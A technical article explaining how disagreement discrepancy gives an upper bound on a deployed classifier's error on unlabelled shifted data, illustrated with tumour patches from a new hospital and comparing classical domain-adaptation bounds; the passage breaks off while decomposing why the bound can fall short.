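# Disagreement discrepancy: bounding a classifier's error on unlabelled shifted data, and the assumption about the critic

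## The problem: bounding error when the new data have no labels

A classifier is a function, now usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers estimate how often it errs by testing it on labelled examples that they kept out of training. This estimate holds for data of the same kind as the training data, but the data often change once the classifier is in use, and the new examples may have no labels. Machine-learning researchers call the change *distribution shift*, and the task of coping with it without new labels *unsupervised domain adaptation*. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) introduced disagreement discrepancy, a quantity from which one can compute an upper limit on the classifier's error on the new data, given an assumption about the true labels.

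### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real distribution shifts, includes microscope images from five hospitals, showing lymph-node tissue from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. The classifier has to decide whether a small square patch of tissue contains tumour. A patch is labelled as tumour if pathologists marked any pixel in its central region as tumour. In the version described in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals and the test set has 85,054 from another, with the two classes in equal numbers. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and earlier work on similar data suggests that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals.

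Developers often train medical models on data from a few hospitals but intend them for use at many more. Differences in how hospitals collect and process data can lower a model's accuracy at the new hospitals, which is why *WILDS* includes a task that tests models on data from hospitals not seen in training.

Newer and larger models still have the problem. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten foundation models, large networks meant as a common base for many pathology tasks. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from, and classifiers built on them tended to confuse an image with images of other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reviews this work and a later comparison of twenty models, in which correcting both the staining and the models' internal representations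 did not remove the drop in performance between centres.

Researchers can measure such a drop on a benchmark like *WILDS* because it has labels for the test hospital too. A hospital that has just installed a classifier may be unable to do this. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that with magnetic resonance imaging a local hospital may use different acquisition protocols and have no expert annotations to check the model against. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for detecting such a drop.

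### Terms and notation

The *source*, S, is the distribution of labelled data on which the developers trained the classifier. In the example, it consists of patches from the three training hospitals. The *target*, T, is the shifted distribution, from which only inputs are available. The *deployed classifier*, ĥ, is fixed, and we want to bound its error. The *true labelling*, y*, is the function that gives every input its correct class.

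The notation ε_D(h, h′) means the probability that classifiers h and h′ put a random input from distribution D into different classes. The *zero-one error* of ĥ on the target is its disagreement with the true labels, ε_T(ĥ, y*), or ε_T(ĥ) for short. It counts each mistake as one and each correct answer as zero, however confident the classifier was. A team can measure ε_S(ĥ) on labelled source data, but it cannot measure ε_T(ĥ) because the target data have no labels.

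Unless stated otherwise, y* is the same function on source and target, so tissue that is tumour at one hospital is tumour at the next. Treating y* as a function assumes that each input has one fixed label, which is a simplification. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats fixed labels as a special case of a setting in which an input's label is random, as when two pathologists could disagree about a patch. Rosenfeld and Garg work with fixed labels and remark that their analysis extends easily to probabilistic ones.

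The network's layers turn an image into successive lists of numbers, and the last list before the output is the image's *features*. A final linear layer then computes one score per class, called a *logit*, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Fitting a new linear layer on the same features gives a different classifier, which may disagree with ĥ on many images.

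### Estimates and upper bounds

Most methods for judging a classifier on unlabelled data *estimate* its error. Li and colleagues' MOVAL is a current example. A network's logits convert into one probability per class, and the highest is its confidence in its answer. If the confidences average 90% over the target inputs, a first estimate of the accuracy is 90%. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so this estimate tends to be too high. MOVAL therefore adjusts the confidences, class by class, until they match the measured performance on labelled source data, and then applies the same adjustment to the target. Across 6,572 test settings, it reduced estimation error on real-world classification tasks by 43% compared with earlier methods. But the procedure cannot check whether an adjustment fitted on the source still suits a particular target.

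Average performance over thousands of settings is a good reason to prefer one estimator to another, but a team monitoring one hospital needs to know how far to trust the estimate for that hospital. Rosenfeld and Garg object that the estimators available at the time were accurate on average over many shifts but came with no indication of how good any single estimate was. In their comparison, these methods usually overestimated accuracy, and by more as the true accuracy fell, so they were least reliable when a warning was most needed.

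An *upper bound* is a number U, computed from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, such that ε_T(ĥ) ≤ U with high probability for each individual shift that satisfies some stated assumption. Suppose the hospital can tolerate an error of 15%. An estimate of 12% does not show that the classifier is acceptable, because the true error could still be 30%. A bound of 12% rules that out with high probability, provided that its assumption holds, and people can at least examine the assumption. Bounds are pessimistic, however. A bound of 40% does not show that the classifier is bad, only that the data cannot rule out an error that high, and the sensible response may be to pay a pathologist to label some patches. The number 1 is always a valid bound but gives the hospital no information; researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. A useful bound has to be valid and also reasonably close to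 the true error.

### Why no bound is possible without assumptions

Suppose that source and target have no input in common, which is realistic for images, since two hospitals will hardly ever produce the same patch pixel for pixel. Take a problem with two classes and two candidate labellings, g and g′, that agree on every source input and differ on every target input. The labelled source data look the same under both, and so do the unlabelled target inputs. Any procedure that works from these data must therefore give the same answer whichever labelling is true. But on each target input ĥ agrees with exactly one of the two, so

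ε_T(ĥ, g) + ε_T(ĥ, g′) = 1.

If ĥ errs on 10% of the target under g, it errs on 90% under g′, so any bound that holds in both cases must be at least 0.9. If g′ contradicts ĥ on every target input, the only bound left is 1, which is vacuous.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, used the same device to prove theorems about learning. In their setting, a learner receives a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample and must output a classifier with low target error. They considered three conditions that might guarantee success: *covariate shift*, meaning that an input's label does not depend on whether it comes from source or target; a small distance between the source and target input distributions; and the existence of one function, in a class known to the learner, with low error on both source and target.

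The simplest example puts the inputs on a line. The source has n evenly spaced points, all of class 0, and the target has n points that alternate with them, all of class 1. The class of functions contains only thresholds, which assign 1 to everything left of some point and 0 to the rest. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both distributions. The two sets of points are also so finely interleaved that any interval holds nearly the same share of each. But a learner that has seen only zeros has no reason to predict 1 for the points between them. This construction leads to a theorem: for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a labelling under which covariate shift holds and the distance between the input distributions is arbitrarily small, yet with probability at least one half the learner's target error is at least one half.

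A companion theorem drops the requirement that the source and target inputs be close, and instead requires a good joint function, one with low error on both distributions. In its example, the target occupies only a narrow strip at the end of the line, where the source has little weight. Whether the strip is labelled all 1 or all 0, some threshold does well on both distributions. The learner cannot tell which labelling is the true one, so it fails in one of the two cases. In the worst case, then, the convention adopted above, that source and target share a labelling, does not by itself prevent high error on the target.

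Both constructions need target inputs that never occur in the source. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) note in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that a shared labelling does determine the target error in principle if every possible target input also has some probability under the source. They call these assumptions strong and add that no statistical test can verify the shared labelling. Sample size is another obstacle. Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the required sample sizes grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. The number of possible photographs is enormous.

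These worst-case results show that misleading labellings exist, so no bound can rest on the data alone. They do not show how often such labellings occur in practice.

### The classical bound and its three terms

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved the bound that later work builds on. The bound applies to two-class problems and a class H of functions that contains ĥ.

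They first needed a measure of how far apart source and target are. The most obvious one is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs, but nobody can estimate this accurately from finite samples, and it takes in sets that have nothing to do with the mistakes of functions in H. They therefore considered only the sets that some function in H can pick out. This gives the *H-divergence*:

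d_H(S, T) = 2 · max over h in H of |Pr_S[h(x) = 1] − Pr_T[h(x) = 1]|.

The divergence runs from 0 to 2 and measures how well a function in H can tell source inputs from target inputs. With source inputs labelled 0 and target inputs labelled 1, let e be the sum of the best function's error rates on the two groups. The divergence between the samples is then 2(1 − e), as long as H contains the opposite of each of its functions.

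Errors are disagreements between two functions, so the bound itself uses a version that ranges over pairs, the *HΔH-divergence*:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|.

The last ingredient is the *joint error* λ, the smallest value of ε_S(f) + ε_T(f) that any single function f in H can reach. The bound is then

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

To prove the bound, let f be the function that attains λ. If ĥ is wrong on a target input, then either f is wrong there too or ĥ and f disagree, so ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(f) + ε_T(ĥ, f). By the definition of the divergence, ε_T(ĥ, f) exceeds ε_S(ĥ, f) by at most ½ d_HΔH. On the source, ĥ and f can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so ε_S(ĥ, f) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + ε_S(f). Combining these inequalities gives the bound. With finite samples, the bound has an additional term that grows with the richness of H.

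In the interleaved-points example, half the divergence is 1/n. The best threshold classifies one target point correctly with no source error, so λ is 1 − 1/n. A classifier that always answers 0 has source error 0 and target error 1, and the bound on its target error is exactly 1. Nearly all of that bound comes from λ. This term is large even though the true labelling is the same function on both distributions, because no threshold approximates that function well.

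Only the source error is easy to obtain among the three terms. The divergence is a maximum over all pairs of functions in H, and finding it is computationally hard even for linear classifiers. In practice, one trains a classifier and uses the value it achieves as an estimate. But that value can't exceed the true maximum, so it gives a lower limit on the divergence, while the bound requires an upper limit. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own experiments on product reviews, where they used such an approximation to compare the shape of the bound with that of the true error.

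The divergence is also usually too large for the bound to be useful. In the same experiments, the approximate distance alone was well above ½ for two of the source domains. The same problem arises in the hospital case. Suppose a linear function of the features recognises which hospital a patch came from with 95% accuracy on each side, which is plausible given how strongly pathology models encode the centre. Its two error rates add up to 0.10, so the H-divergence is at least 1.8. If H also contains a constant function, the HΔH-divergence is at least as large, and half of it is at least 0.9. With a source error of, say, 0.03, the bound is at least 0.93 before λ is added, however well ĥ does at the new hospital. The staining differences that identify the hospital may cause ĥ to make far fewer errors than this. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every classifier in H, although the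 monitoring team only needs it to hold for ĥ.

Breitholtz and Johansson tabulated 25 published bounds for this setting. Even when the training and target data share a labelling and their inputs overlap, 22 of the bounds contain a term that can't be estimated without target labels, and none of the papers had computed its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds on digit images and chest X-rays, and all four were vacuous. Under assumptions chosen to be favourable, some became tight after they used part of the training data to choose the starting point of the analysis, which suggests that much of the looseness came from the finite-sample terms.

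λ raises a different kind of difficulty, since more computing power would not help. It includes the target error of f, and measuring that takes target labels. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough of these would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place; for their reviews they judged λ negligible and left it out. That is defensible where one set of word weights probably works for every product. For a new hospital it would be a guess about the very thing in question.

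Later work has tightened the divergence by fixing one function of each pair as the classifier under study and letting only the other range over the class, as in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026). Even this quantity can be intractable to compute for simple classes. The bound also still contains λ, which is unavoidable in the worst case and generally impossible to estimate without target labels. A bound that a hospital can compute must replace λ with an assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg chose one that compares the true labelling with a second classifier trained to disagree with the classifier under study.

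## Disagreement discrepancy and the bound built on it

### Definition and identity

The *disagreement discrepancy* of two classifiers h and h′ is the rate at which they disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the source:

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

If two tumour classifiers disagree on 3% of the patches from the training hospitals and 31% of those from the new hospital, their discrepancy Δ is 0.28. Δ is symmetric in the two classifiers, but exchanging source and target reverses its sign. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when the classifiers disagree more often on the source. The HΔH-divergence takes the absolute value of this difference, but a team worried about losing accuracy at the new hospital cares only about the positive direction.

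The true labelling also assigns a class to every input, so it can take the place of h′. For any classifier h,

ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*).

The identity holds because error is disagreement with y*. Therefore Δ(h, y*) equals ε_T(h) − ε_S(h), and adding ε_S(h) gives ε_T(h). The identity is exact and needs no assumption about the shift. It is nearly a tautology, because Δ(ĥ, y*) is just the increase in the error of ĥ from source to target, but it is useful because it puts everything unknown into a single number. The team can measure ε_S(ĥ), so it needs only an upper limit on Δ(ĥ, y*).

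If the two hospitals labelled the same tissue differently, the identity would need a correction. *ODD* (2025), a later variant of the method, adds a term for the difference between the source and target labellings, which is zero when they agree. By the triangle inequality, a correction equal to the share of target inputs on which the labellings differ is large enough, but measuring that share requires target labels.

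### Putting a critic in place of the true labels

Computing Δ(ĥ, y*) requires target labels, but computing Δ(ĥ, h′) for another classifier h′ requires no labels, because it only compares the two classifiers' outputs. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore look for a classifier, which they call the *critic*, whose discrepancy with ĥ is at least as large as that of the true labelling. If the critic's labels were correct, ĥ's accuracy would drop from source to target by at least as much as it really does.

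The critic comes from a class H, which in their work contains the linear functions of the network's features or of its logits. Let h* be the function in H that has the largest discrepancy with ĥ. The *critic assumption* is

Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h*),

and together with the identity it gives ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, h*). The assumption concerns only ĥ. It may fail for other classifiers in H without affecting the bound, so it has to hold only for the kind of classifier that people actually deploy, such as one that ordinary training on source data produces.

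Finding h* is computationally intractable. In practice one trains a critic h′ on finite samples by maximising a smooth substitute for Δ, and h′ may fall short of h*. Rosenfeld and Garg respond by making the assumption about the critic that training produces:

Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h′).

This assumption is slightly stronger, since Δ(ĥ, h′) cannot exceed Δ(ĥ, h*). The difference shrinks as the samples grow and as the substitute gets closer to the real disagreement count. The classical bound had the same problem with its divergence, and the stronger assumption sets the problem aside but doesn't solve it. A badly trained critic can make the bound too low, which is worse than making it loose. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), which restates the bound, says its accuracy depends critically on the estimate of the discrepancy.

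Because the identity is exact, the bound ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, h′) holds exactly when the assumption Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h′) does, apart from sampling error. In the example of the interleaved points, the assumption fails for the classifier that always answers 0, which has source error 0 and target error 1. The best threshold critic disagrees with this classifier on one target point and no source points, so the discrepancy is 1/n, and the bound is also 1/n even though the target error is 1.

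### The theorem and its proof

A real team has samples and not distributions. Suppose that it holds out n_S labelled source examples and n_T unlabelled target inputs, none of which played any part in training ĥ or the critic. Write ε̂_S(ĥ) and Δ̂(ĥ, h′) for the source error and the discrepancy measured on these samples. Rosenfeld and Garg's main theorem states that, if the critic assumption holds for h′, then with probability at least 1 − δ

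ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε̂_S(ĥ) + Δ̂(ĥ, h′) + √[ (n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ].

The logarithm is natural. The team chooses δ, the acceptable probability of an unlucky sample. This probability does not include the chance that the assumption is false.

To prove the theorem, start from the assumption, which gives

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ, y*) + ε_T(ĥ, h′) − ε_S(ĥ, h′).

The right-hand side contains true rates, and the team has only measured ones. The question is how far the measured sum might fall below the true sum by chance. Rosenfeld and Garg write the measured sum as a total of independent contributions, one from each example. A target input contributes 1/n_T if ĥ and the critic disagree about it, and 0 if they agree. A source example enters two of the rates, with opposite signs, because a mistake by ĥ raises the sum and a disagreement with the critic lowers it. Its contribution is

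- 1/n_S if ĥ is wrong and the critic gives the same wrong answer,
- −1/n_S if ĥ is right and the critic disagrees with it,
- 0 otherwise.

The last case includes examples where ĥ is wrong and the critic disagrees with it, because the mistake and the disagreement cancel. With three or more classes, the critic can disagree with a wrong answer and still be wrong itself. In the first preprint, Rosenfeld and Garg assigned 0 only to examples that the critic gets right, so examples where ĥ and the critic give different wrong answers had no value. The version published at the NeurIPS conference uses the definition given here, and the theorem is the same in both.

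The remaining step is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of independent random quantities. If the i-th quantity always lies in an interval of width w_i, the probability that the expected sum exceeds the observed sum by t or more is at most

exp(−2t² / Σ w_i²).

Each target contribution lies between 0 and 1/n_T, so its width is 1/n_T, and the n_T squared widths add up to 1/n_T. Each source contribution lies between −1/n_S and 1/n_S, so its width is 2/n_S, and the squared widths add up to 4/n_S. Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for t gives

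t = √[ (4/n_S + 1/n_T) log(1/δ) / 2 ],

which is the last term of the theorem before one puts the fractions over a common denominator. The factor of four thus comes from the double role of the source examples. A source contribution can swing across twice the range of a target contribution, and the inequality squares the range. For the two samples to add equally to the uncertainty, the team would need four times as many source examples as target inputs.

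This term does not grow with the richness of H, whereas the corresponding term in the classical bound does. The held-out data are used to evaluate one critic that has already been trained, so the term does not need to cover every function that training might have chosen. However, Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples. Patches cut from the same slide share a patient and a staining batch, so a hospital that counts thousands of patches from a few slides as independent samples will get a bound that is too low.

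### A worked example

Suppose that ĥ misclassifies 5% of the held-out source patches, and that the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the source and 31% of the target. The discrepancy is 0.31 − 0.03 = 0.28, and the bound before the sampling term is 0.05 + 0.28 = 0.33. This is slightly more than the 31% target error that ĥ would have if the critic's labels were the true ones. The bound takes only the increase in error from the critic and adds it to the source error, which the team measured against real labels.

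With δ = 0.01, Rosenfeld and Garg's default, the sampling term and the bound depend on the sample sizes as follows.

| Source examples | Target inputs | Sampling term | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.034 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.057 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.097 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.107 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 68 | 0.187 | 52% |

Cutting the source sample to a tenth increases the sampling term more than cutting the target sample to a tenth. This is inconvenient because the source examples need labels, while a hospital produces unlabelled target inputs every day. With 10,000 source examples, the sampling term would be 0.030 even if the target inputs were unlimited.

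Some of the shifts in BREEDS, a group of image benchmarks on which Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method, have only 68 test images. The sampling term alone is then about 0.19, and the bound greatly overstates the error for reasons unrelated to the shift. Requiring more certainty increases the term much less. With 10,000 examples on each side, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it from 0.034 to 0.042.

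### The procedure

Rosenfeld and Garg call their method Dis². A team that wants to apply it to a deployed classifier would proceed as follows.

1. Split the source and target data into a training part and a held-out part. The held-out source examples need labels and must not come from the data on which ĥ was trained.
2. Run ĥ on all the inputs and record its predictions, together with the features or logits that the critic will take as its input.
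3. Train several critics on the training part to agree with ĥ's predictions on the source and to disagree with them on the target, varying the starting point and the training settings.
4. Measure each critic's discrepancy with ĥ on the held-out part and keep the largest value.
5. Add the held-out source error, this discrepancy and the sampling term.

Only the source error in the last step uses true labels. The third step leaves the network unchanged and trains only a small linear critic, so it takes little compute compared with training ĥ.

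The held-out part matters because a critic can fit chance patterns in its training sample. In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, critics reached an average discrepancy of 0.83 on their training data but only 0.33 on new data. Using the training figure in the bound would usually give a value too close to 1 to be useful.

The theorem applies to a critic chosen without the held-out data. Keeping the largest held-out value appears to violate this condition, because the team uses those data to choose the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg explain the choice only as a way to ensure a conservative bound. The following justification is not in their paper.

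Suppose that the team trains critics h₁, …, h_k before it looks at the held-out data, and that the critic assumption holds for at least one of them, h_j. Nobody needs to know which one this is. Since h_j existed before the held-out data came into play, the theorem applies to it, and with probability at least 1 − δ

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε̂_S(ĥ) + Δ̂(ĥ, h_j) + the sampling term.

The largest of the k measured discrepancies is at least Δ̂(ĥ, h_j), so substituting it can only raise the right-hand side, and the resulting bound holds whenever the one for h_j does. The team therefore does not have to adjust δ for the number of critics it tried. This works only for the maximum, so training twenty critics and reporting the smallest bound would carry no such guarantee.

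This makes the bound somewhat looser, because the largest of many noisy measurements tends to exceed the true value. Rosenfeld and Garg mention that teams with plenty of data could instead choose the critic on one half of the held-out set and measure its discrepancy on the other. With 10,000 examples from each distribution before the split, this would raise the sampling term from 0.034 to 0.048. The assumption would also have to hold for the particular critic the team chose.

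### What fixing one classifier gains

The HΔH-divergence ranges over all pairs of functions in H, whereas Dis² fixes ĥ as the first function and varies only the second. If ĥ belongs to H, the resulting discrepancy is at most half the divergence, and it can be much smaller. In the hospital example, half the divergence was at least 0.9. A critic with a discrepancy of 0.9 would have to agree with ĥ on patches from the old hospitals and disagree with it on nearly all patches from the new one. To do this, it must combine recognising the hospital with ĥ's decision, which a single linear function generally can't do.

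Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate the difference with a drawing of points in a plane, where the task is to separate circles from squares with a straight line. Source and target lie apart, so the divergence takes its maximum value and the classical bound is vacuous for every classifier. For one line that separates the source classes, a linear critic can reach a discrepancy of at most about 0.5, which limits the target error to about one half. For another such line, a linear critic can agree with the classifier on the whole source and disagree with it on the whole target. The bound for this second classifier is 1, which is appropriate because a simple labelling could make all its target answers wrong. The data are the same in both cases, so a distance between source and target alone could not distinguish the two classifiers.

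Holding ĥ fixed also makes it easier to find the critic. With two classes, the search is an ordinary classification problem in which source inputs are labelled with ĥ's predictions and target inputs with the opposite class.

### Earlier measures that fix one classifier

Kuroki, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy*, computed a discrepancy in this way for two-class problems. They fixed the function in H with the lowest source error, which one can approximate by training on the source labels. Their measure is the most that another function's disagreement with this fixed function can differ between the source and the target. To compute it, they relabelled the data as just described, trained a second classifier, and subtracted the sum of its error rates on the two groups from 1. The second classifier acts as a critic, although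 they don't call it one. The running time grows with the cube of the number of examples. For the discrepancy over all pairs, the running time of even a simplified algorithm, which they devised for comparison, grows with the eighth power of the sum of the number of examples and the number of input dimensions.

Kuroki and colleagues wanted the measure mainly for choosing between source datasets. In a small artificial test with two candidate sources, the measure was 0.27 for one and 0.49 for the other, and classifiers trained on them had target errors of 0 and 0.49, respectively. A distance based only on distinguishing source inputs from target inputs ranked the two sources in the wrong order. They also proved a bound on target error, but it includes the rate at which the best source classifier and the best target classifier in H disagree on the target. Measuring this rate requires target labels,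 and they expected it to be small when source and target are close.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, let the fixed classifier be any member of H. Their *disparity discrepancy* is the largest value of Δ(ĥ, h′) over H, the same quantity as in Rosenfeld and Garg's intermediate bound. For problems with many classes, they replaced the disagreement count with a *margin* loss. Under this loss, a disagreement is full if the second classifier does not score ĥ's answer above every other class, and partial if it does so by only a small amount. They trained features to make the resulting *margin disparity discrepancy* small. Their bound on target error still contains λ, now defined with the margin loss. They argue that λ can be quite small if the class is rich enough.

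Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, did set out to judge a given classifier on unlabelled target data. They compared it with a set of *check models*, networks trained to predict the source labels from features that look alike on source and target. Their *proxy risk* is the highest rate at which any check model disagrees with ĥ on the target, without subtracting the disagreement on the source. By the triangle inequality,

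ε_T(ĥ) ≤ proxy risk + the target error of the best check model.

The second term again needs target labels, so Chuang and colleagues assumed that some check model does well on the target and used the proxy risk as an estimate. A larger set of check models is more likely to include a good one, but may also include a poor one that disagrees with ĥ for no good reason and inflates the estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this the work closest to their own, but object that nobody can compute its bounds in practice, and that the method has too many settings to tune and does not scale to modern deep networks.

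All three bounds are informative only if some function in the class comes close to the true labels on the target. The critic assumption is weaker in this respect. If f is the function that attains λ in the classical bound, the triangle inequality gives

Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, f) + λ ≤ Δ(ĥ, h*) + λ.

So when λ is zero, the assumption holds for the best critic, and otherwise it can fail by at most λ. In the interleaved points example, it fails by exactly λ, which is 1 − 1/n. But the assumption can hold even when λ is large, because the critic does not have to resemble the true labelling. The critic may disagree with ĥ on one set of patches while ĥ's real mistakes lie in another, as long as the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true labelling's.

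## Why the critic class must be restricted, and what is then assumed

### What an unrestricted critic does

If H contained every possible function, the critic assumption would hold for the best critic automatically, because the true labelling would be one of the candidates. But the bound would then usually be useless. To see why, write p_S(x) and p_T(x) for the densities of the two distributions, which measure how much probability each puts around the input x. Only inputs on which the critic disagrees with ĥ contribute to the discrepancy, so

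Δ(ĥ, h′) = ∫ (p_T(x) − p_S(x)) · 1[h′(x) ≠ ĥ(x)] dx,

where the last factor is 1 if the classifiers disagree at x and 0 if they agree. An unrestricted critic can make this choice separately at every input. Disagreement raises the discrepancy where p_T exceeds p_S and lowers it where p_S exceeds p_T. The best critic therefore disagrees with ĥ wherever the target density is higher and agrees with it everywhere else, as *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* also derives. Its discrepancy is

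∫ max(p_T(x) − p_S(x), 0) dx = TV(S, T).

This is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability between S and T over all sets of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues set it aside as too hard to estimate. The bound becomes ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + TV(S, T).

Suppose, for simplicity, that patches differ only in whether their stain is light, medium or dark. The proportions are 60%, 30% and 10% at the old hospitals, and 10%, 30% and 60% at the new one. The best unrestricted critic disagrees with ĥ on every dark patch and nowhere else, which gives a discrepancy of 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. This calculation doesn't depend on ĥ's answers, so the advantage of fixing ĥ is lost, and any two classifiers with the same source error get the same bound even if one of them is far better on dark patches.

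The result is worse with real images. Two hospitals hardly ever produce the same patch, so their distributions barely overlap, the total variation distance is close to 1, and the bound is vacuous. A team also couldn't easily check whether its own case was an exception. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan point out in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) that, even in simple cases, the number of samples needed to test whether two distributions are close grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

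### The two assumptions

Removing functions from H can only lower the largest discrepancy, and with it the bound. If H contains only ĥ, the discrepancy is 0, the bound equals the source error, and the critic assumption amounts to the claim that ĥ does no worse on the target than on the source. The choice of H is therefore a compromise between a bound that needs no assumption but is nearly always vacuous and a low bound that assumes the shift does not increase the error. Rosenfeld and Garg choose linear functions of the features or logits.

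Assumption 3.3 is the version of the critic assumption for the best critic, h*: Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h*). It holds automatically if y* belongs to H, because h* maximizes Δ(ĥ, ·) over H. It can fail only if y* is outside H, as may happen when H is a class of linear functions.

The theorem uses Assumption 3.5, Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h′), where h′ is the function in H that maximises a concave surrogate for the discrepancy measured on the samples. A concave surrogate is a substitute for the disagreement count that has no false peaks at which gradient methods could get stuck. This version can fail even if y* belongs to H, because the function that maximises the surrogate may have a smaller discrepancy than y* has. Rosenfeld and Garg indicate roughly how far apart the two versions are. If the assumption holds for the best critic, then with high probability

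Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h′) + O(√[log(1/δ) / min(n_S, n_T)]) + γ,

where O(·) hides a constant factor and γ depends on how closely the surrogate follows the true disagreement count on the data at hand. They leave both extra terms out of the theorem, on the grounds that the bound held in their experiments without them. That is an empirical reason, and it depends on how well their critics were trained.

Retraining ĥ changes both sides of either inequality, so a team has to make the assumption again for each retrained classifier.

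### A one-dimensional example

Let the source be uniform on [0, 1]. The target has half of its probability spread uniformly over [−1, 0] and the other half uniformly over [1, 2]. The deployed classifier ĥ assigns 1 to every input above 0.5 and 0 to the rest. The true labelling agrees with ĥ on the whole source, so the source error is 0. The critics are thresholds that assign 1 either to everything above a cut-off or to everything below it.

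A threshold that points the same way as ĥ has a discrepancy of at most 0. To disagree with ĥ on any of the target, its cut-off must lie past one end of the source, and it then disagrees with ĥ on half the source and at most half the target. If a threshold points the other way and has its cut-off at 0, it assigns 1 to the left interval and 0 to everything else. It then disagrees with ĥ on the entire target and on the source inputs above 0.5, so Δ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A cut-off at 1 gives the same value, and no threshold gives a higher one.

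The bound is therefore 0.5. Without the restriction it would be 1, because source and target do not overlap. The classical bound is also vacuous here, since two threshold classifiers can agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target. This happens when one assigns label 1 to everything above 0 and the other assigns it to everything below 1.

Whether the bound holds depends on the true labels of the target, which the team cannot see.

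| True labels on the target | Target error of ĥ | Bound | Is the bound valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as ĥ everywhere | 0 | 0.5 | Yes, but loose |
| 0 on the right interval, same as ĥ on the left | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes, with equality |
| Opposite to ĥ everywhere | 1 | 0.5 | No |

In the middle row, the true labelling y* assigns 1 only to inputs between 0.5 and 1. No threshold classifier can do that, so y* lies outside H, but the critic assumption still holds. The best critic is a poor approximation of y*. It is wrong on half of the source, where the team knows the labels, but the bound only needs its disagreement discrepancy to be large enough.

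The labelling in the last row breaks the assumption. It agrees with ĥ on the source and contradicts it on both sides, so it must change class at 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding functions with at most two changes to H would not raise the bound, because none of them has a discrepancy above 0.5. If H included functions with three changes, one of them would match this labelling, and the bound would rise to 1 and be valid in all three rows. A modest enlargement of H may therefore not change the bound, and a slightly larger one may make it vacuous.

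The labelling in the last row also shows why the assumption has to refer to one classifier at a time. A classifier that assigns 1 only to inputs between 0.5 and 1 makes the same predictions as ĥ on the source, and the best threshold critic again reaches 0.5. Under these labels, however, the new classifier errs only on the left interval, so its target error is 0.5 and the bound holds. The assumption therefore fails for ĥ but holds for the new classifier, even though the source, target, true labelling and critic class are the same.

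### Where a shortfall can come from

When the true error exceeds the bound, the cause lies in some combination of the samples, the training of the critic and the critic class. Leaving aside the theorem's sampling term, the difference between the true error and the computed sum splits exactly into three parts:

ε_T(ĥ) − [ε̂_S(ĥ) + Δ̂(ĥ, h′)] = sampling error + training gap + class gap,

where

- sampling error = [ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, h′)] − [ε̂_S(ĥ) + Δ̂(ĥ, h′)],
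- training gap = Δ(ĥ, h*) − Δ(ĥ, h′),
- class gap = Δ(ĥ, y*) − Δ(ĥ, h*).

The sampling error exceeds the theorem's sampling term with probability at most δ. More data tends to reduce the error, and choosing a smaller δ lowers the limit on that probability.

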